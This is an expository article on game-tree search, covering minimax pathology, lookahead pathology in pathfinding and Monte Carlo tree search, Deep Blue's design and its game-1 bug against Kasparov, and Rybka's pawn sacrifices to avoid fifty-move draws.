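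Wilson and colleagues proposed a remedy for games that do suffer from this pathology. Their program tracks the likely error in each score and, when searching below a position would make its score less reliable, uses the evaluation function's direct score instead. In their worked example, a two-ply search with a 10% error rate at the bottom, this reduces the chance of misjudging the top position from 17.3% to 9.1%. However, the method takes a lot of computation and requires the evaluation function's error rate, and Wilson and colleagues saw no obvious way to combine it with alpha-beta-style pruning. In a game without the pathology, an ordinary program would search deeper in the same time and win.

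### Why depth helps in chess

Chess programs play better when they search deeper, although on Beal's first model they should get much worse with every ply, because chess has about 35 moves per position. In a tournament between versions of the chess machine Belle, whose results Kaindl reproduces, the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½. Something in the model must be wrong for chess, and researchers have disagreed about what.

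Beal's own answer, from 1982, was that results cluster. When one side is a queen ahead, nearly every legal move leads to the same outcome. He added a clustering factor, f, to his model. It is the fraction of positions whose moves all lead to the same result because of this tendency and not by chance. With 16 moves per position, search reduces errors if f is above about 0.3.

Beal then checked the ending of king and pawn against king, for which he had complete results. With the pawn on a rook's file, all moves led to the same result in 17,773 positions and to different results in only 2,870. If the results had been scattered at random, only about a quarter of the positions would have been uniform. He estimated f at 0.7 to 0.8, depending on the file. This is strong evidence that results are not scattered at random in that ending, although an ending with three pieces may not be typical of chess.

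Pearl doubted that real games were uniform enough for deeper search to give worse decisions. In a passage Kaindl quotes, he says he can hardly imagine a chess position too strong for a deliberately stupid move to spoil. Kaindl replied that most of the moves a full-width search tries are stupid, so most of the positions it scores are already so good for one side that another blunder would not undo the advantage.

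Pearl preferred to explain the benefit of searching deeper by traps, which are moves that end the game early. The program can score a finished game without error, and these scores improve the ones above them in the tree. Bruce Abramson tested a related idea in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* by running the same game-playing program with two evaluation functions. One detected wins only at the bottom of the tree and produced pathology, while the other detected them at various levels and did not. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* also cites a mathematical result that the pathology goes away if each position in a pathological tree has a high enough chance of ending the game.

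Traps in this strict sense can hardly explain why searching deeper helps in chess. In Kaindl's counts from the program MERLIN at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship, positions that ended the game usually made up less than 0.1% of the search tree. Searching deeper helps even when the program never reaches such a position. Kaindl thought a broader definition of traps was more promising, since much of what a chess search finds is forced gains and losses of material that the evaluation function cannot detect without search.

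Luštrek questioned how the early models represented error. In his thesis, which he summarises in *Pathology in heuristic search*, he kept Beal's independent positions but gave them real-number values and added random noise of a constant size to the scores. The pathology disappeared without any clustering. When the game is level, nearby positions are nearly level too, so a little noise can easily make a slight advantage look like a disadvantage. Further down the tree, many positions are clearly won or lost, and the same amount of noise rarely changes which side appears to be winning. A deeper search therefore starts from more reliable evaluations, which is enough to offset the growth of errors as values are passed back up the tree. Beal's model excludes this effect by assuming the same error rate at every depth.

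A program can misjudge positions and still rank its moves correctly. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, describe a study by Sadikov and colleagues of the king and rook against king ending. Deeper searches gave less accurate scores but could lead to better moves, because the errors were similar across all the positions and left their order intact. Beal mentions a finding from work with Smith in 1994 that minimax can improve on even completely random evaluations. This is probably because the highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so the search favours positions in which its side has more moves.

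Kaindl concluded that pathology came from the models' assumptions and did not occur in practice. Pearl considered it established that searching deeper amplifies errors, and held that other processes merely hid this in common games. On both views, chess engines should gain from depth on average. The views differ on whether deeper search should give worse decisions in parts of real games, which researchers could test.

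### Branching, similarity and fine scoring

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) studied pathology, in which searching deeper gives worse decisions, using artificial trees and three real games. In the artificial trees, pathology was more likely and more severe when positions had more moves, neighbouring positions were less alike, and the evaluation function used fewer distinct scores.

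The effect of the number of moves per position depends on the number of possible scores. At each level, minimax keeps one score out of B and discards the rest, and alternating between the highest and the lowest removes the extremes. Luštrek points out that if there are few possible scores to begin with, only two are left after a few levels, and the model behaves like Beal's. This happens sooner with more moves per position, so the program needs finer scoring to avoid it. Chess has many moves per position, which makes pathology more likely, but engines score in hundredths of a pawn, and a single move usually changes the score only a little. Luštrek checked the size of these changes with the chess program Crafty on 450,000 positions and found that the scores of successor positions had a roughly bell-shaped distribution around the original position's score.

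The 2010 study found pathology in every real game it tested. Zuckerman and colleagues report that it affected 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgames and 19.7% in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. Deeper search still gave better decisions in the endgames as a whole. Kalah, an African board game, showed pathology throughout when positions had enough moves, though the experimenters had modified the rules to make testing easier. Kaindl's claim that pathology does not occur in practice was therefore too strong, but he was right that it gives chess programmers no reason to search less.

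Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game that either player can win must contain locally pathological parts, because it must contain lost positions, and searching below a lost position amplifies errors. The argument assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true of real evaluation functions. Also, every move at a lost position loses, so an error there does harm only if it leads to a wrong move higher up the tree.

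Some reports of pathology involve a different mechanism. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022), about a program for Pokémon battles, calls that game's trees pathological because each extra turn of search adds guesses about the opponent's choices, hidden information and chance events. Those guesses would accumulate even if the program scored every position perfectly.

### Pathfinding on game maps

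The most widespread pathology was found in a task with no opponent. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Vadim Bulitko studied how a computer-controlled character finds its way across maps from a commercial role-playing game. The program looks up to d moves ahead and picks the square at the edge of that area with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. The initial estimate ignores obstacles, so it is never too high. The character walks to the chosen square, and the program searches again. After each search, the program raises the estimate for the square where the search began if it proved too low, which eventually gets the character out of dead ends.

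Luštrek and Bulitko set 1,000 problems on five maps and had the program solve each one at every search depth from 1 to 10. In 92.8% of the problems, searching one move deeper produced a longer route at least once. This is a lenient test, since one longer route in nine comparisons is enough to count, and most problems had no more than three. Still, a games programmer who chose a deeper search would often have got a worse route.

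The maps were not the main cause of the pathology. When the researchers tested individual squares, without letting the program update its estimates, the search chose the right first move at one depth and a wrong one at a greater depth for only 3.9% of the squares. When they tested groups of squares as large as those visited in a typical problem, 16.9% of problems showed pathology.

Most of the difference came from two features of the program that worked as designed. The first was updating the estimates, which helped shallow searches more than deep ones. When the researchers measured errors with the original estimates instead, the share of pathological problems fell from 93.7% to 70.4%. The second was the timing of the searches. A character that looks d moves ahead also walks d moves before looking again, so it reconsiders more often when its searches are shallow. When it searched after every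 move regardless of search depth, only 39.8% of the problems produced a longer route at some greater depth.

Luštrek and Bulitko suggest that optimistic estimates also contribute. The search favours squares with low estimates, so the more squares it examines, the more likely it is to pick one whose estimate is far too low. Searches that write programs have a similar problem when their scoring is faulty.

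### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax takes the best score at each level, while Monte Carlo tree search averages the results, so pathology in one doesn't imply pathology in the other. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Khoi Nguyen and Raghuram Ramanujan (2022) asked whether UCT, the standard version of Monte Carlo tree search, can make worse choices with more visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT eventually finds the right move doesn't exclude this, since its choices can get worse before they improve.

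To test this, they needed very large games in which they knew the true result of every position. They generated positions only as the search reached them. If the player to move is lost, every move loses. If the player to move has a win, one move chosen at random keeps it, and each other move loses with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. With γ = 0, every move from a won position keeps the win, and with γ = 1, only one does.

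The main experiments used games 50 plies long, so that the search rarely reached the end. For each combination of settings, UCT chose the opening move in 500 games, using between 10 and 100,000 visits. Its evaluation function had fairly realistic errors, because it scored each won or lost position by drawing at random from the scores that the chess engine Stockfish 13 had given, without searching, to chess positions of the same kind.

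With γ = 1, more visits led to worse choices at every setting tested. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the builder's constant in the UCT formula strongly favoured exploration. With γ = 0.5, it almost never happened. Minimax with alpha-beta was also susceptible, particularly when γ was 0.7 or higher. The three-factor account predicts most of this, since a high critical rate makes neighbouring positions less alike. But that account links pathology to coarse scoring, and these scores were fine-grained, so the pattern of the errors probably matters as well as the number of possible scores.

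Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that, with γ = 1, pathology occurs even with a perfect evaluation function if the exploration constant c is large enough. For a search of N visits, the condition is

c ≥ √(N³ ÷ (2 ln N))

For 100 visits this means a c of about 330, whereas the usual settings of UCT correspond to between about 1.4 and 2 in the same notation. Nobody would choose such a value, but it makes the mechanism easy to see. The search spreads its visits evenly, so most of them go to the deepest positions it has reached. With two moves per position, the shares of positions below each move that are won for the searching player are:

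| Plies below the move | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |

The gap halves with every ply and is only a tenth of a percentage point ten plies down. A perfect evaluation function gives the right answer on the first visit to each move. Later visits obscure that answer by averaging it with thousands of positions that look much the same under either move. In the experiments, pathology often appeared with far smaller constants than the theorem requires.

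How closely chess resembles these games is relevant to the old dispute between Pearl and Kaindl. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions and used 20-ply Stockfish searches to estimate their critical rates. In about 40% to 50% of the positions, more than nine in ten of the alternative moves turned a favourable score into an unfavourable one, which supports Pearl. Later in the game, most positions had a rate close to either 0 or 1, so Kaindl's safe positions exist too. The method probably exaggerates the danger because it treats any positive score as a win and any negative score as a loss, so a move that takes a player from slightly better to slightly worse in a level position counts as losing a won game.

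They found few signs of pathology when they ran UCT on Pearl's board-splitting game, although memory limits kept those games small. It is still unknown whether pathology affects UCT in real applications, and they advise users to plot decision quality against the number of visits before relying on a longer search.

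## Deep Blue: parts that interacted and moves that looked like faults

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It combined many of the devices described so far and ran them on hundreds of processors at once. Its builders later wrote and talked openly about how the parts interfered with one another. The main technical account is *Deep Blue* (2001), by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. Campbell put most of the chess knowledge into the machine, Hoane looked after the search software, and Hsu designed the chips.

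### Two searches in one machine

The machine had 480 special-purpose chess chips, 16 for each of its 30 general-purpose processors. During the match it searched an average of 126 million positions a second, or nearly 23 billion in three minutes. Its evaluation function could recognise about 8,000 features of a position.

The search ran in two stages. Near the root of the tree, the ordinary processors ran a software search with elaborate rules for extending forcing lines. When this search reached its depth limit, it passed each position to a chip, which searched the last few plies, usually four or five in the middlegame, and then ran a quiescence search. The chips were far faster than software, but their search was simpler and its general form was fixed in silicon, while the builders could still rewrite the software search.

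The evaluation function was also in the hardware. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), an interview recorded in 2005, Campbell explains that in an ordinary program every new feature slows the search a little, so programmers have to balance chess knowledge against search depth. Deep Blue's chips detected all their patterns in parallel in a fixed time, so extra patterns didn't slow the search. But once IBM had made the chips, the team could only decide how much each pattern should count and in which contexts. If they needed a pattern that the chips lacked, they had to find a substitute for it in software.

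Because the search was split between software and chips, the rules applied to a line of play depended on its depth in the tree. Suppose the software search would extend a line because one side threatens mate. If the other side can insert a delaying move or two, the threat moves down into the part of the tree that the chips search, where that extension does not exist. The chip may then stop and score the position just before the mate. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report horizon effects caused by differences between the two searches. They had already met anomalies at the boundary between hardware and software in Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought. These effects can occur even when neither search contains an error, and making the software search more sophisticated can increase the difference between the two.

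Dividing the work among hundreds of processors also made Deep Blue's searches hard to repeat. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that game trees are not "embarrassingly parallel", the programmers' term for jobs that are easy to split up. A processor that starts on a branch without the bounds that alpha-beta needs will waste much of its time, so Deep Blue had to establish a position's rough value before distributing the branches. Which processor got which branch, and what information it had by then, depended on small differences in timing, so the same position could produce a different search the second time. The builders did not consider this a major problem for the machine's play, but it made testing and debugging harder. Programmers normally investigate a strange move by setting up the position again and watching the program choose, but Deep Blue might not repeat the move.

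### Search explosion and dual credit

Deep Blue's builders heavily emphasized extensions because strong players calculate forcing lines very deeply. But a program can't simply extend every forcing line. Even the ordinary check extension lets a line made up only of checks and replies run to twice the nominal depth. If the program also adds a ply for each forced reply, the remaining depth never falls, and the line continues until the forcing moves run out.

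The number of lines also grows. With three forcing moves available each time and one reply to each, ten pairs of moves produce 3^10 = 59,049 lines. Under the more generous rule, the program must still search the full original depth beyond each of those lines, with about 35 moves at each position once the forcing moves stop. Programmers call this search explosion. It is worst when both players have threats, because each player's moves then keep triggering extensions for the other's replies.

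Deep Blue handled this with a scheme called dual credit. A forced move earned a credit, often a fraction of a ply, and the program kept a separate total for each side. When one side's total passed a threshold of 2, the program exchanged some of it for extra depth and subtracted the same amount from the other side's total. The search therefore went deeper only when several forced moves came close together.

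Suppose White moves first, both sides are making forced moves, and each move earns its side a credit of 0.7 (an invented figure). After White's third forced move, the totals are 2.1 for White and 1.4 for Black. White is over the threshold, so the program adds one ply and deducts 1 from each side's total, leaving White with 1.1 and Black with 0.4. Black's next forced move raises its total to 1.1, but without the deduction it would have reached 2.1 and immediately earned a second extra ply. If the line started with ten plies to run and continues like this, it ends after 13 plies, rather than the 20 it would reach without the deduction.

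Seven plies in a single line involve more search than the number suggests, because they include all the side branches that leave the line on the way down. The scheme's drawback is that a forcing line occasionally stops short. The threshold, the size of each credit and the amount deducted are design parameters, but their effect depends on how often forced moves cluster in the positions that arise, which the team had to find out by running the machine.

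### Moves that had to be bugs

In an interview, Campbell recalls that while preparing for the two Kasparov matches (Deep Blue lost the first, in 1996), the team often saw the machine play a move that upset them and that "had" to be wrong. They would assume a bug, investigate at length, and find that every other move lost or made the position significantly worse. As the programs got stronger and the team removed more errors, a strange move was almost always a good one.

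His explanation is that human players use censors. A strong player discards most moves without considering them, then does the same for the replies. The censors are nearly always right, but each occasionally rules out a move it shouldn't. A program that searches nearly every move avoids these omissions, so it sometimes finds sequences that people can follow afterwards but would not have looked for. When a move looks strange, the reason therefore lies partly in the observer's censors and partly in the program.

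The best-known early example came twenty years before the match. In Toronto in August 1977, in the first round of the second World Computer Chess Championship, the Soviet program Kaissa played Black against the American program Duchess. White gave check with the queen on a8. The obvious reply was to move the king to g7, but Kaissa put a rook on e8, where the queen could take it without being recaptured, and went on to lose. Spectators thought the move was a blunder. Sports Illustrated, in *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977), blamed an undiscovered bug, and the following year the magazine BYTE published a report under a title that attributed the loss to a bug.

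The game score in the Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1977* alone shows otherwise. If the king goes to g7, White sacrifices the queen with check on f8, and the king has to take it. White's bishop then gives check from h6, and whatever Black replies, the rook comes to c8 and mates within three more moves. The combination works because Black's own rook on e7 blocks the diagonal along which Black's queen would otherwise guard f8. Moving that rook to e8 loses it but opens the diagonal, so the queen sacrifice no longer works. Every white move in the combination is a check, so the line takes little computation to search, but a human player is likely to discard a move that gives away the queen.

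Kaissa's choice resembles the horizon effect, in which a program also gives up material to avoid a bigger loss, but here the sacrifice did prevent the bigger loss. Giving up the rook may still not have been the best practical choice, because Duchess might have missed the mate. Like any minimax program, Kaissa chose a slow loss over the mate. A human player might well have moved the king and hoped that Duchess would not see it.

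So a strange move is poor evidence of a bug, and Campbell's experience suggests that we can't infer much about the correctness of the code from good moves either. He says that you can find "the most horrendous errors you can imagine" in a chess program that has been playing sensibly all along, because the search keeps choosing lines that hold on to material and satisfy the evaluation terms that work. For example, suppose a faulty term adds 0.3 of a pawn to the wrong kind of position. It can change the choice only between moves that are already within 0.3 of each other. Losing a rook lowers the score by 5 pawns, so the search will still avoid a move that does that. The program plays slightly worse than it should, but nobody is likely to notice from the results.

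This made the daily work slow. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who joined the team full-time in August 1996, played against the machine and sent in daily notes about moves he distrusted. Deep Blue had not actually played many of these moves. It printed its predicted line of play as it searched, and an odd move might appear there for one iteration and then vanish. Campbell had to work out whether the fault lay in the search, in the evaluation, or with Benjamin, who was sometimes wrong about the move. He says this took the vast majority of his time. The team also periodically reran a large set of test positions to check that a change had not caused problems elsewhere.

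Some errors were too large for the search to compensate for. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article, reports that in February 1997 the machine began to find a nonexistent extra queen in positions far down the lines it was searching. One of the newly designed chips caused the error, and the team needed two weeks to adjust the software around it. The team had had more trouble with the 1996 match. Campbell recalls that the final chips arrived three weeks before it began and that programming errors crashed the system during play. Deep Blue still won one of the games.

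### The rook move in game 1

On 3 May 1997, in the first game of the rematch, a bug caused Deep Blue to make a strange move. Kasparov, playing White, was clearly winning, with pawns close to promotion on f6 and g6. Deep Blue could have given check by moving its rook to f5. According to ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, White still wins after that check, but in some lines he needs a dozen more moves and has to choose carefully where to put his king. Deep Blue instead moved the rook to d1 (44...Rd1), which neither gave check nor stopped either pawn. Kasparov advanced a pawn to g7, and the Deep Blue team resigned.

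Two of the builders, Campbell and Hsu, attribute the move 44...Rd1 to a bug. In Stephanie Foo's radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Campbell says that the machine was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched to a completely different one at the last second. Because of the bug, he says, it "had played a random move". Hsu writes in *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), quoted in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, that the machine had been going to play the check on f5, and that the team had met the bug before. In a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen, a smaller version of the machine, Deep Blue Jr, had reached a promising position and then given up a pawn for no apparent reason. The fault was in how the program handled its time control. Hoane worked late after game 1 and fixed it, more than a month after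 the team first had trouble with it.

The accounts agree on the main points, and Hsu's detail about the clock fits Campbell's memory of a last-second switch. They also suggest why the bug was so hard to catch. Campbell says in his interview that Deep Blue allotted a certain time to each move, gave itself more if things were going wrong when that time ran out, and had a final cutoff it could not exceed. A fault in this kind of code might show up only when a search ended in an unusual way, though this is a guess, since neither man describes the faulty lines. If it is right, a search that did not repeat itself exactly would have made the fault even harder to reproduce.

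Press accounts of the bug mostly go back to Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), for which Silver interviewed Campbell. Some describe the bug as if it were a feature. Coldewey, in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, wrote that Deep Blue picked a move completely at random when it was cornered. Hsu's account contradicts this, because Deep Blue had a good position against Christiansen when the same thing happened. As a participant in the forum thread points out, nobody wrote a routine to choose random moves in difficult positions. The program had an error, and when something triggered it, the resulting move was effectively random. The rook move was therefore a bug in the strict sense, because the search had found a better move and the program failed to play it.

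### The wrong game

Other reports attach the bug to the wrong move. The bug occurred on move 44 of the first game, which Deep Blue lost. The moves that people admired were 36.axb5, an exchange of pawns, and 37.Be4, a quiet bishop move, both from the second game, which Deep Blue won. In Wired, Klint Finley quoted the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead" and then reported that this move was the result of the bug. World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) places the decisive moment on "the 44th move of the second game". According to the game scores in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Deep Blue's 44th move in that game was a king move out of check.

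Kasparov found the second game hard to believe. He had expected a computer to win a pawn by playing its queen to b6 on move 37. *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (Nautilus, 2014) quotes him as writing that the machine had turned down a decisive short-term advantage and shown "a very human sense of danger". He later suggested that people had intervened.

Deep Blue's log for that move, which the programmer Robert Hyatt posted in the forum thread, shows how the machine arrived at the bishop move. After ten plies it still ranked the queen move first, with a score of 55 on its own scale. At eleven plies the queen move's score fell to 32, and the bishop move took first place with 37, about three minutes into the search and shortly before time ran out. Hyatt then gave the position to his own program, Crafty, on much later hardware. Crafty also ranked the queen move first initially,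 and switched to the bishop move at its 23rd ply, after about half a minute. The two programs prune and count depth differently, so their ply numbers aren't comparable. Hyatt concluded that the queen move does not win a pawn and that Kasparov had miscalculated.

This explanation is convincing for the bishop move. An extra ply changed the choice, as it does in thousands of other positions, and a slightly earlier cutoff would have produced the move that Kasparov expected. The log doesn't cover the pawn exchange one move earlier, but the evidence suggests that it came from a deliberate change by the team. Benjamin told the New York Times that Deep Blue used to make any pawn exchange that opened a file for its rook, and made it too early. The team changed the evaluation so that a rook earned points for standing on a file that might open later. In game 2, Deep Blue could have exchanged pawns on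 b5 from move 20, but it first placed both rooks on the a-file behind its own pawn and didn't exchange until move 36. Hsu's book also mentions the importance of the potential open file in its passage on the aftermath of game 1.

If that explanation is right, Benjamin foresaw the kind of behaviour that surprised Kasparov, though not the game in which it would matter. In 1997 the evidence was less clear. Frederic Friedel, then Kasparov's computer adviser, said that the commercial program Fritz reproduced 80% of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or two and most of the rest after six to eight hours, but never found perhaps 1% of them, even with hints. In 2005 Campbell said that current programs reproduced practically every move, given enough time. He was defending his own machine, but anyone with a chess program can check the claim.

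### What Kasparov made of it

Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up after the first game trying to find the logic in the rook move. The next day Kasparov resigned the second game after Deep Blue's 45.Ra6, though analysts soon judged that he could probably have drawn. Campbell suggests that Kasparov missed the draw because the first game had led him to overestimate the machine, and he assumed that it would not have allowed one. Silver goes further, saying in a passage quoted by Boyd (2015) that Kasparov decided the odd play in game 1 "must be a sign of superior intelligence".

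The evidence for the first half of this story is thin. Campbell says he does not know whether it is true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that he had asked Kasparov, who called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play. Kasparov has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is also the only direct witness. Campbell's account is secondhand, since he was not with Kasparov's team that evening.

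Greengard does support the second half. In his account, the shock came in game 2, when Kasparov set a kind of trap that computers always fell for and Deep Blue played a much stronger move. When the machine later made a bad move that allowed a draw, Kasparov gave it the benefit of the doubt and did not look for the draw. Campbell and Greengard agree that Kasparov overestimated the machine, but disagree about which move led him to do so. In Greengard's version, a correct move that looked impossible for a computer was enough to hide an ordinary mistake eight moves later, without the bug. Hsu's book discusses that mistake under the heading "A Bad Move That Wins".

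The forum thread contains a little independent evidence that the rook move could mislead an expert. Hyatt had written chess programs for decades and had proofread the manuscript of Hsu's book, but he had forgotten the passage about the bug and at first dismissed the story as nonsense. Another participant points out that Hyatt also offered an analysis in which 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue could find, which would have meant that it was searching incredibly deep. Hyatt withdrew this when someone quoted the book to him, but he still thought it a stretch to blame the bug for Kasparov's defeat.

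## Rybka and the fifty-move rule: giving up material to avoid a draw

Rybka, when it was the top chess engine, gave up a pawn to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule and went on to lose the game.

The draw would have come from the fifty-move rule, which lets either player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Any capture or pawn move resets the count. The rule stops a player who can't win from playing on forever. Engines that implement it score a position as 0 when the count reaches 100 plies.

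The rule matters most when the weaker side has a fortress, a position it can hold indefinitely despite being behind in material. In an extreme example from William Hartston's *Chess / Deep Blue seizure* (1996), White is far behind, but a wall of pawns shuts in Black's rooks and bishop, so White cannot lose if he does nothing. White can capture a rook with a pawn, but this loses because it lets Black break through the wall. Most programs of the time took the rook, since their evaluation functions scored being one rook behind as better than being two behind. Some programs had special rules for totally blocked pawns, but Hartston expected even these to fail if a bishop replaced one pawn in the wall.

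### How the sacrifice comes about

Suppose a program searches 20 plies and its evaluation function gives it +1.5 in a position where the opponent has a fortress. Until 80 plies have passed without a capture or a pawn move, no line in the search reaches the fifty-move limit, so the program scores aimless moves at +1.5 and keeps making them. After that, any line without a capture or a pawn move ends in a draw, which scores 0. If the best line that restarts the count loses a pawn and scores +0.5, the program gives up the pawn because +0.5 is higher than 0.

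This can happen without a bug in the code. Extra material usually is an advantage, a draw is worth 0, and the search applies the fifty-move rule correctly. The program goes wrong because its evaluation function doesn't detect the fortress. The horizon effect also makes programs give up material, but that sacrifice only delays the loss. Here the sacrifice prevents the draw, which was the best result the program could get.

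Even after its search reaches the fifty-move limit, the program may wait until the count has almost run out before giving up the pawn, because a line that gives it up a few moves later gets the same +0.5 score.

In this example the program would stop after one pawn, because giving up a second would leave it at −0.5, which is worse than a draw. A program that overrates its position by more will go further. Suppose it scores itself at +3.5, but 3 of those points are for rooks that can't get into the game. Each time the limit approaches, it gives up another pawn:

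| Pawns given up | Program's score | Score without the 3 points for the rooks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −2.5 |

The program would now accept a draw rather than give up a fourth pawn, but it is probably too late. The opponent has three more pawns than the program accounted for and can use them to make progress, which also restarts the fifty-move count.

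### The game against Zappa

In September 2007 Rybka played a ten-game match in Mexico City against another engine, Zappa. By move 60 of the fourth game, Rybka had a queen and five pawns against two rooks, a bishop and a pawn, but Zappa had a reliable fortress. In *What a way to win*, the journalist Peter Doggers attributes Rybka's positive score to its extra material. But both sides had 14 points by the usual count, so Rybka's evaluation must have weighted the pieces differently or counted something else, such as its advanced pawns.

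Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw. Zappa's operator, Erdogan Günes, declined, although Doggers thought Zappa had no winning chances. Doggers was standing next to the board and asked what was going on. Günes knew that the fifty-move limit was approaching and expected Rybka to sacrifice a pawn to avoid it. Doggers published his account after the match, but he says he heard this explanation before Rybka gave up the pawn, so it was a forecast rather than hindsight.

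The game score in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Zappa versus Rybka 2007* shows that Rybka avoided the draw only three plies before the limit. After its move 60.f5, 97 plies passed without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka then pushed a pawn to h6, where a rook took it. By move 122 it had lost two more pawns and won one back, which left it two points behind in material. These later losses were unrelated to the rule, since the count had restarted at move 109. The one sacrifice was enough to turn the game against Rybka, and Zappa gave checkmate on move 180. Zappa won the match 5½–4½, and a draw in this game would have made it 5–5.

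Günes had predicted what Rybka would give up and roughly when. But winning a pawn did not guarantee a win, and nothing in Doggers's account suggests that Günes had foreseen the rest of the game.

Rybka failed to break down another fortress in the ninth game. It was three pawns ahead when the players exchanged rooks, leaving each side with one bishop. The bishops moved on squares of opposite colours, so Rybka's bishop could not drive Zappa's king and bishop from the squares they were guarding. The game ended in a draw with Rybka still three pawns up.

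### Nakamura's blocked positions

In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka in a game with three minutes a side. Sam Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were blocked, then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka was well ahead in material but had no way through. As the fifty-move limit approached, it pushed a pawn to open the position, which Copeland considers a serious mistake. Nakamura eventually broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops and gave checkmate on move 271.

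Each of the two rook sacrifices adds about two points to the engine's score by the usual count of piece values. Rooks are worth little in a blocked position, but with a higher score a program will give up more to avoid a draw, as the table shows. Nakamura was also helped by the clock. According to Copeland, Rybka missed a fortress of its own after the pawn push because it was very short of time, so it might have drawn a slower game.

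This kind of sacrifice doesn't always lose. In *More on computers and humans*, Mackenzie (2008) describes his 2004 game against the engine Fritz 7, set to a reduced strength. He blundered away material, and the position then became completely blocked. Fritz made 49 aimless moves and pushed a pawn, made 48 more and pushed another, and finally conceded a draw on move 192. A later version, Fritz 9, analysed a position from this game for fifteen minutes at full strength and still evaluated White as 2.6 pawns ahead.

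Mackenzie thought a programmer could write a routine to detect a total blockade. He was less hopeful about positions that are almost blocked, because it is unclear when the routine should apply. Hartston's bishop in the wall raises the same difficulty.

Rybka's code was secret, so neither Günes nor Nakamura could have predicted the behaviour by reading it. But anyone who knew that an engine counted material, scored a draw as 0 and applied the fifty-move rule could work out without the code what it might do in a fortress. Players could also learn from watching the engine. Copeland remembers strong players on the Internet Chess Club finding ways to beat it or draw against it by trial and error, which was easier because it repeated its strategic mistakes from game to game.

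### Does an engine need to know the rule?

An engine will give up material to avoid a fifty-move draw only if it takes the rule into account. In a forum reply in *how do engines that implement 50move Rule avoid this ?*, the programmer H. G. Muller wrote that adding the rule can lower an engine's Elo rating as easily as raise it. Some engines are reluctant to push pawns even in a won endgame, and the approaching draw usefully pushes them to make progress. But if an engine that already makes progress whenever it can has got nowhere in fifty moves, Muller argued, the position is probably a draw regardless of its evaluation, and "blackmailing" the engine into restarting the count only helps it lose.

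Another contributor, Evert, suggested keeping a separate count for each player. A player's count would restart only when he captured something or pushed a pawn, and the program would score the position as 0 if the side that was ahead had done neither for about 40 moves. Letting the opponent capture a piece would no longer count as progress. But Rybka's 109.h6 was a pawn push, so it would still have restarted White's count.

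### Contempt

A programmer can also change the score an engine gives a draw. Most engines of Rybka's time had a setting for this called contempt. With a contempt of 0.6, the engine scores a draw at −0.6 instead of 0, so it avoids draws unless it evaluates its position as more than 0.6 of a pawn behind.

In *The Dzindzi*, Larry Kaufman (2008), a member of the Rybka team, explains why he set the value of a draw to −0.6 pawns for a match between Rybka 3 and the grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili. Rybka played Black without its f-pawn in every game. It put White's initial advantage at 0.91 or 1.17 pawns, depending on White's first move, so a draw still scored better than Rybka's starting position. But Kaufman didn't want Dzindzichashvili to be able to get a draw after losing most of his advantage. Rybka won the match with one win and three draws. Contempt can't prevent a draw that the opponent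 can force, or one in a position where neither side has winning chances left.

In a fortress, contempt makes the problem worse. With a draw scored at 0, the program that gave up a pawn and went from +1.5 to +0.5 would not give up a second, because its evaluation would fall to −0.5. With a draw scored at −0.6, it gives up the second pawn too. Scoring a draw at +0.6 would prevent even the first sacrifice, but the program would then accept draws in positions where it had a small but real advantage.

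### Programs that count only the win

The programs discussed so far in this section measure their advantage in pawns. A program that maximises its probability of winning has a different weakness, because its objective doesn't include the size or speed of the win.

In Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by 50. Suppose a program is choosing between two moves. One keeps its 20-point lead and has an estimated 97% chance of winning. The other gives up ten of those points to settle a dangerous group of stones and has an estimated 98% chance. The program chooses the second move. Go players call a move slack if it concedes points unnecessarily, but this concession is sensible because it makes the win safer.

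Other slack moves gain nothing. When every reasonable move wins with a probability of about 99.9%, the differences between them are smaller than the errors in the estimates, so the program has no good basis for choosing the move that keeps more points. A builder could also reward the program for its winning margin, but it might then take risks in a won game to win by more. Ignoring points can lead a losing program to play much worse moves, as it did with AlphaGo.

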